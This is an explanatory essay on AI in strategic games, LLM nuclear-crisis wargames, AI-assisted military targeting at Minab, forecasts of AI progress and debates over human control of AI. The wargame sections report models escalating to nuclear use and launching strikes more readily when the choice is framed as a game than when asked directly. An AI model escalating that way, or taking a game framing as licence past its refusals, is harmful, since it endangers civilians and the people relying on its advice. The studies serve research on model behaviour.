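Bail decisions combine the factual and moral parts of a judge's job. Whether a defendant will commit a crime before trial is a question of fact, and AI might learn to predict it, although courts never find out what the people they kept in jail would have done. But even if everyone agrees that the risk is 15%, they can still disagree about whether that is high enough to jail someone who hasn't been convicted.

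## Strategy against opponents: games, negotiation and war

Unlike a disease, a rival in a game, a negotiation or a war will change plans to fool an opponent. AI has still beaten some of the world's best players at games of strategy. Between 2016 and 2022, each new game added a difficulty for AI as researchers moved from Go, where both players see everything, to poker, where players hide their cards, and then to Diplomacy, where they make and break alliances.

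### Go and looking ahead

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, so looking only four moves ahead means considering almost four billion sequences.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's AlphaGo made this manageable with two neural networks. A policy network picks out promising moves, and a value network estimates who is winning. If the policy network narrows each turn to five moves, looking four moves ahead means checking only 625 sequences. The value network can then evaluate the resulting positions without playing the game to the end. AlphaGo learned first from expert games and then from self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself.

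AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board, which people had thought was at least a decade away, according to Silver and colleagues. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Experts had underestimated AI, as they later did with mathematics. But Go suits AI unusually well, because a program can simulate the game exactly and the rules determine who won.

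### Poker and the right number of bluffs

A good move in Go is good however often a player makes it, but a bluff in poker works only if the player doesn't bluff too often. Suppose there is $100 in the pot and a player bets another $100. Her opponent can fold or pay $100 to see her cards. If he pays, he gains $200 when she is bluffing and loses $100 when she is not.

| Share of her bets that are bluffs | His average result if he pays |
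|---|---|
| None | Loses $100 |
| One in three | Breaks even |
| One in two | Gains $50 |

If she never bluffs, he will always fold and her best hands will earn little. If half her bets are bluffs, he will always call. If a third are bluffs, he does equally well by calling or folding, so he can't exploit her.

Pluribus, a six-player poker program built by Facebook AI and Carnegie Mellon University, learned this kind of balance from self-play alone. After each practice hand, it went back over one player's decisions and worked out how much better or worse the other options would have done (Facebook AI, 2019). It could calculate how its opponents would have responded because they were copies of itself. It then chose the better options more often in later hands. Training took eight days and would have cost less than $150 on rented computers.

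During a real game, Pluribus also searched a few moves ahead, allowing for opponents who might change their strategy. Before each move, it calculated what it would do with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets would not give away its cards.

Facebook AI tested Pluribus over 10,000 hands of poker against professionals, five at a time, who had each won more than $1 million playing the game. At a dollar a chip, Pluribus would have won about $5 a hand (p = 0.021). The professionals had 12 days to find a weakness. Pluribus did not adapt to them, because its strategy was balanced enough that it didn't need to.

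In a two-player game with a fixed prize, the right kind of self-play will eventually find a strategy that nobody can beat on average. That guarantee doesn't extend to six players, though Pluribus won at six-player poker. Facebook AI warned that poker players have little chance to talk or collude, and that self-play can fail even in very simple games where players need to coordinate.

### Diplomacy and the need for allies

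In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all submit their moves at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

Self-play works badly in Diplomacy because a player needs allies, and human allies have their own habits and expectations. Two programs that practise together might learn to pass each other on the left, which works until they meet people who keep to the right. Meta's researchers built a self-play program that was better than any human at a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it did poorly in games with several people because it did not play as a human ally would expect.

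Their next program, Cicero, therefore also learned from 125,261 games between people, as Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. One part of Cicero predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and chose Cicero's own. This part trained by playing against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour. A language model then wrote messages to fit the chosen moves. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

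Cicero looked like a breakthrough in negotiation, but later tests suggest that it won mainly through better tactics. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). Cicero won nearly all of them, but people could reliably tell that it was an AI, and it was less persuasive and less deceptive than they were. Its design partly explains this, since it based its messages on the moves it planned to make.

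The same team also had copies of Cicero play one another, some with messages and some without. The best form of communication gave a copy 0.2 more supply centres (the game's points), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Playing as France instead of Russia gave it 2.8 more. Messages may help copies of one program less than they help people, but Cicero didn't need them to play well.

### General language models as players

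General language models can attempt any game that someone can describe in words, whereas AlphaGo, Pluribus and Cicero could each play only one. The language models played badly at first. *GameBench*, a 2024 comparison, found that no model matched people across its games and that GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides a way to test any language model on the full game of Diplomacy without the special training that Cicero needed.

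In 2025, Kenneth Payne of King's College London and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran a tournament that tested AI models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, collecting almost 32,000 decisions. In each round, a player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even among hostile players, with disastrous results. Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Such consistent habits are a weakness because an opponent can learn them.

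Models now also play against teams of officials in military exercises. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, describes a wargame in which AI played Russia against a human NATO team in an Arctic conflict.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) then put Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. The two countries in each game loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

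Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it would do and then chose its actual move. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Nuclear moves carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made them more extreme, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
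|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it used nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it threatened the enemy's cities, or went further | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it launched all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game without a deadline in which GPT-5.2 played itself. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times an accident had escalated a less extreme nuclear move. Across more than 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions among the 30 options. Nuclear moves seldom deterred opponents, who de-escalated in response only a quarter of the time.

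GPT-5.2's behavior changed most under a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns and often did less than it had threatened. Gemini then cited this record of empty threats and predicted a conventional attack, but on turn 19, close to defeat, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes.

Some of this escalation came from the game's rules and briefings, which gave a player who wanted to win little reason to make concessions. Each turn, the side that chose the more extreme move gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. Nuclear strikes wore down both armies, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. The briefings also encouraged the models to use force. According to one, failing to strike first would mean "certain destruction", and according to another, backing down would drive allies away.

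Payne replies to a related criticism, that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave in certain ways, by pointing out that each model played both countries and that the three behaved very differently in the same setting. This shows that the choice of model matters, but not how much the rules added to escalation, because they applied in every game. A comparison with people playing the same game would help, but Payne did not run one. He does cite a 2024 study of a simulated US–China crisis, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts.

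### Whether a model would treat a real crisis as a game

Models may also behave differently when nothing appears to be at stake. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models. Several refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same choice was a move in an academic game.

In Touchent's game, only one side has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins at once with no risk of retaliation. The instructions do not mention civilians. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which a model launched even though its side was already winning comfortably.

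| Model | Instructions in English | Instructions in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The language a model reasoned in also affected how often it launched. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write out all its reasoning in English, launches rose from 40% to 93%. When the instructions stayed in English but the model reasoned in Japanese, launches fell to 37%. Touchent suggests this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells more on their victims.

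Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises through wargames, argue that results like Payne's are evidence about language models, not about how people would behave. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they also suggest why the models escalated. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat. To make deterrence work, governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public texts would learn the threats without the doubts.

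People may also escalate more in abstract games. A policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, cites a 2021 study that found heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in the use of nuclear weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites one possible reason, that abstraction hides the harm to people.

These are good reasons not to read 20 games out of 21 as a forecast, but they apply equally to any simulation in which a model behaves well. The more useful finding is that the models' choices changed easily with a deadline, a description of the task or the language of their notes. An adviser that unstable would be dangerous in a real crisis even if it were peaceful on average.

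### Maven and the school in Minab

Armed forces already use AI to prepare attacks. The United States began its war on Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Its planners relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data. Two missiles struck a primary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

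The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, that the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound and that the targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard site. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to that database. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said some staff at US Central Command relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated information.

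They also blamed the order to attack rapidly and overwhelmingly, as well as cuts to the teams that assess the risk to civilians. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from any of these teams had reviewed the school.

Palantir responds that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The company and the officials could both be right, because software can meet the terms of its contract and still do less than its users expect. Palantir has since enabled Maven to recheck the intelligence behind a target, according to a person familiar with the matter.

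No published evidence shows that AI chose the school on its own. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) cites the head of Central Command, who said that people make the final decision about what to attack. That safeguard is weak if they see only the same outdated record as the software.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The mission's report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes. The Pentagon began its own investigation in March but had not released its report by 21 September, according to the Los Angeles Times.

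### What games have that war lacks

| | Go | Six-player poker | Diplomacy | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the player see the true position? | Yes | All but the cards | All but the others' plans | Often not |
| Can a program simulate it exactly? | Yes | Yes | The board, but not the people | No |
| Is there an agreed score? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is self-play enough practice? | Yes | Yes | No, it also needs human games | No |

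A Go program searches from a board position that is known to be correct. At Minab the starting information was wrong, and searching further ahead from wrong information only improves the plan for a situation that doesn't exist.

A model can also learn the wrong lesson from a simulator. A model that played Payne's game millions of times would probably become very good at it, but it would be learning Payne's rule that the more extreme move gains territory. Nobody knows how far that is true of real nuclear crises, because there has been no nuclear war between great powers to check it against. Cicero's developers could correct its habits using more than 125,000 human games, but there is no comparable record of diplomacy, and many of its most important discussions are secret.

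The score is just as hard to supply. Territory is easy to measure, but a government may also care about casualties, its allies, the next election and whether the peace will last. Its ministers may disagree about how much each matters. An AI trained to optimise for only one of these goals could succeed by that measure and still leave the country worse off.

Smaller military problems are more like games, because planners can simulate a supply route reasonably well, agree on what counts as a late delivery, and compare thousands of schedules before choosing one. Tuomas Sandholm, whose laboratory developed much of the technology behind Pluribus, has founded a company, Strategy Robot, to apply that technology to defence.

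## What experts expect between 2027 and 2031

AI has already diagnosed patients, run shops and played out nuclear crises in simulations, but there are only forecasts of what it will do in the next five years. The best-known forecasts come from the heads of companies that sell AI. These executives have seen unreleased models, but they also raise money on the promise of better ones.

### What company leaders and their critics expect

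OpenAI has the most specific targets. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

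OpenAI chose that definition and did the measuring, and its figures suggest an intern who needs a lot of help. Over about six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

The 2028 goal has no settled definition either. Fortune (2026) describes a system that would set its own research questions. OpenAI's announcement describes one that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI behave as people intend) under human supervision, which a system could do even if people still chose every question.

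Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has repeatedly changed his predicted date for AGI. The table combines statements reported in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* and a critical post by Gary Marcus.

| When Hassabis spoke | Forecast for AGI | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
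| December 2025 | Five to ten years away | 2030 to 2035 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years away | 2031 to 2036 |
| April 2026 | A "very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years away | 2028 or 2029 |

The middle of Hassabis's range moved at least four years earlier in ten months. The change doesn't seem to come from an easier definition of AGI. In January he required every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and in October he still meant the full range of abilities. Tom's Guide attributes part of his new confidence to progress with agents. Hassabis has acknowledged that he uses some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, so his public dates may not be purely forecasts.

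In February, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would arrive within ten years, and thought it might take only one to three, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial podría cambiar tu empleo en solo tres años* (2026). He expected businesses to adopt it more slowly than it improved, though faster than any earlier technology. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports that in January 2025 Amodei expected AI to be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by January 2028.

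Altman has been less willing to give a date for AGI. Marcus quotes an interviewer who recalled Altman saying that the term was underdefined and that he wished people could agree AGI had already gone by. Hassabis replied that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term.

Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, accepts Hassabis's January definition and concludes that AGI will not arrive this decade. He has no AI model to sell, but he has built much of his public reputation on criticising the industry. He wrote before AI solved two Millennium problems, but those proofs would not meet the definition, because Hassabis had said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one. Narayanan and Kapoor think the date matters less, because they expect adoption to be slow whenever the technology arrives.

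### Which tasks come first

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

The experts' answer is hard to reconcile with another they gave in the same survey. They expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks at the same success rate by the end of 2026. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so not reaching eight hours until 2030 implies at least two and a half years per doubling, compared with about four months recently. Some experts may have expected a slowdown, or doubted that METR would have enough long tasks to measure performance at eight hours.

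AI may already be able to complete tasks that take a person eight hours with an 80% success rate. In November, METR estimated that the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person about a working week. The task length for an 80% success rate has usually been four to six times shorter, which would make it roughly seven to ten hours.

| Task | Expected by | Who expects it |
|---|---|---|
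| Well-defined research jobs of up to a few days | September 2026 | OpenAI, which says it has met this goal |
| Forecasting events as well as top humans, using general-purpose models | End of 2026 | Scott Alexander |
| Doing AI research as well as the best human researchers | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | AI Futures Project |
| Advancing deep learning under supervision | March 2028 | OpenAI |
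| Day-long software jobs, at 80% success | 2028 or 2030 | Superforecasters and LEAP experts |
| The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029; not this decade | Hassabis; Marcus |
| At least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | LEAP experts |

Only the forecast for day-long software jobs gives a success rate, so "reliably" is undefined in the other rows. Taken together, the forecasts have AI matching the best researchers a year or more before it can be trusted with a day's programming, an odd order that no single forecaster expects. The AI Futures Project expects AI to master coding first and research soon afterwards, while the LEAP experts expected coding itself to take years longer than that.

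Experts disagree more deeply about whether AI will master research early or late. The AI Futures Project and OpenAI expect AI to automate AI research before most other professional work. Marcus expects original science to be among the last things AI masters, as did Hassabis in January. The two groups may be thinking of different kinds of research. Researchers improving a training method can run many quick experiments and score the results. A new theory of physics may take years to test, and nobody knows in advance which question it will answer. AI could therefore become an excellent AI researcher well before it produces anything like general relativity.

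### Advising on policy

Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, hopes to use AI forecasters to find the policies that would most reduce the risks from AI. Good policy advice needs causal forecasts. The specialists he interviewed expected models to get better at conditional forecasts gradually, not suddenly once they fully grasped the idea. They would not guess whether today's systems are better or worse at such forecasts than an average smart person.

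Randomised trials would be a good test of whether an AI can predict what a policy will cause. Suppose a government holds a lottery to offer a training course to half the unemployed people who apply. If 46% of those offered a place find work, compared with 42% of the rest, the course's estimated effect is four percentage points. An AI and a group of economists could each predict the results of several hundred such trials before they were published. If the AI were clearly more accurate, including on unfamiliar kinds of policy, that would be strong evidence of causal skill. It would not show that the AI could advise on a treaty or an interest rate, because no government can assign those by lottery.

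### Setting a research agenda

The forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and OpenAI's 2028 goal, at least as Fortune describes it, both imply that AI will soon choose research directions well. There is little sign that OpenAI's researchers use agents for this today. The company found that its agents' output grew in every category of work between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. This is only weak evidence about the agents' ability, because researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

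Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be extraordinary, but the examiners would already know which problem was worth working on, and the way they set the task could reveal it to the system. Developers would also have far less text from before 1911 than they use to train a modern model, so a system might fail only because it had too little to learn from.

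A laboratory could run a more ordinary test by having AI and its senior researchers each choose 20 projects, with equal budgets. Suppose eight of the AI's projects succeed and four of the researchers' do. If the two were equally good at choosing, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 30% of the time, so the laboratory would need many more projects, perhaps over several rounds, to be sure. AI's research taste could therefore surpass people's for a year or two before anyone had shown it convincingly.

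### Learning a job from experience

Hassabis lists continual learning and better memory among the advances AGI still needs, and Dwarkesh Patel long held a similar view. Amodei thinks AI may not need to learn as people do. He told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that models learn well from the text they can take into account at one time, which can now be a million tokens (word fragments) long.

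A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 30 working days for a new employee who reads, hears and writes 25,000 words a day. The AI could learn from its first six weeks on the job this way, but would then have to rely on notes and summaries unless developers lengthened its context. Amodei says the only obstacle to a longer context is the work of running the model on so much text.

He also expects wider training to fill many of the gaps. He says early language models trained on a narrow range of writing did not generalise well, and that they improved when developers trained them on text from across the internet. He thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

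An employer could test whether an AI had learned from its job by waiting six months, then giving the same new tasks to that AI and to a fresh copy of the same model. If the experienced AI did much better, the difference must have come from experience. If they did equally well, either the model could already do the job or it had failed to learn it.

### Managing an organisation for a year

In late 2024 Amodei predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and give orders to people and other AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. He gave no date for this. Hassabis said in April that long-term planning still needed a major advance. An AI-managed gift shop in San Francisco was still losing money in September.

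A fair test would need human managers in the same position. A retail chain could assign 20 similar shops to AI and 20 to people, with equal budgets, and after a year compare their unpaid refunds and broken promises as well as their profit. Only five such tests could be run one after another between 2027 and 2031, and the model in each would be a year old by the time the test ended. This delay is a reason to expect convincing evidence only some time after AI gains the ability.

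### Judgement without a score

AI could also disappoint, most likely by continuing to improve at tasks where a computer can check the answer while hardly improving at judgements that nobody can score. METR's November results looked a little like this, since models finished week-long tasks but designed no useful evaluations.

Amodei would reply that training doesn't require an exact score. Developers already use what he calls subjective rewards, such as people's ratings of a model's answers. But people can rate only what they can see, and AI's research ideas lost more of their appeal than experts' ideas did once researchers tried them.

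Training examples would also be scarce. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times in an afternoon, but a company with 1,000 AI-run shops would get only 1,000 full-year results each year, many of them decided by location or luck. Amodei acknowledges that models need far more data than people do, which makes the shortage worse. Simulated businesses would help to the extent that they resemble real ones.

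Some specialists told Alexander that forecasters' underestimates since 2022 may amount to one large mistake, because different AI abilities tend to improve together. They expect future errors to even out. If they are right, anyone who now speeds up every forecast to compensate will overshoot. A clear sign of this would be if, by 2029, AI usually finished a month's programming work, but experts in blind reviews still rated its research plans and policy advice no higher than in 2026.

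### Chips and power

Growth in computing power has driven much of AI's progress, and that growth has slowed. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

Suppose an AI ability needs 30 times the computing power developers have today. If that computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, they will have enough in 3.7 years, in the second half of 2030. If growth slows to 1.5-fold a year, they will have to wait 8.4 years, until 2035. Better methods would make both dates earlier.

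A shortage of electricity could cause such a fall. Epoch AI estimated that the computers at Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September, needed about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. Even if new chips did 40% more computing per watt each year, 2.5-fold annual growth would mean that each year's new chips needed 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's, and ten times as much after four years. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as AI removes other obstacles to research, so a shortage of it may do the most harm when research is otherwise speeding up.

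### A deliberate slowdown

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it for safety work. Altman agreed that development needed pacing, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". However, Outlook India pointed out in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither endorsed the whole plan and that the companies were still investing heavily in stronger models. A delay of one or two years would move Hassabis's estimate for AGI from 2028 or 2029 to between 2029 and 2031, so AGI might still arrive within this period.

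Anthropic's own training delay is a smaller step, though the company will extend it if its safeguards are not ready in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei also wants a law requiring every company that builds a much stronger model to wait 60 to 90 days, instead of the 14 days that Anthropic waits.

The effect of a 90-day wait depends on how much each new model speeds up research. Suppose each generation takes four months to develop with the newest model's help, and researchers use the previous model during the wait.

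| Newest model's speed-up over the one before | Time per generation with the wait | Time for five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 4.6 months | 23 months |
| 2 times | 5.5 months | 27.5 months |
| 4 times | 6.3 months | 31 months |

Without the wait, five generations would take 20 months. The rule therefore causes little delay while AI helps modestly with the research, but much more if AI starts to take it over, which is the scenario Amodei wants to slow.

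Companies can also work around restrictions. In August OpenAI limited the use of its Astra model in research after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by shifting computing power to other models. A rule that covered only the strongest models might slow a company's overall research much less than it appeared to.

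It is uncertain whether any such rule will become law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but the White House may resist it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes stopping altogether, calling a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

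### Permission to decide

Even an AI that can make a decision well needs someone's permission to make it. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees agree that humanity will, and should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, had written three days earlier that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Altman had said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch".

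Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that the case against autocracy applies equally to government by AI, even if AI would govern more efficiently, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He distinguished government by AI from letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. The Straits Times notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, including a February comment in favour of handing AI the cases where lives and safety are at stake.

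The three companies compete for the same customers, and all sell AI that takes over people's tasks. Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published five days after the Axios report, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

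Amodei's distinction is clear for driving a car and for doing the work of a parliament, but many decisions fall between the two. Deciding who gets a loan, a hospital bed or bail is a specific task, but it also exercises power over people who did not choose the system. Amodei wants governments, companies, individuals and society at large to decide together how much AI may do alone, depending on the use and its consequences, which leaves these middle cases to be settled one at a time.

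The European Union's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring borrowers and helping judges apply the law. In July 2026 an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

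These rules guarantee that somebody can overrule the AI, but not that the person will have the time or information to do it well. An official who approved every recommendation could still formally comply with much of the law, although the Act also requires developers to help overseers notice when they are trusting a system too much. Frequent overruling also causes mistakes, since a doctor who rejects good advice makes more of them than the AI would alone. The Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, so its oversight rules will not apply to software that helps European armies choose targets.
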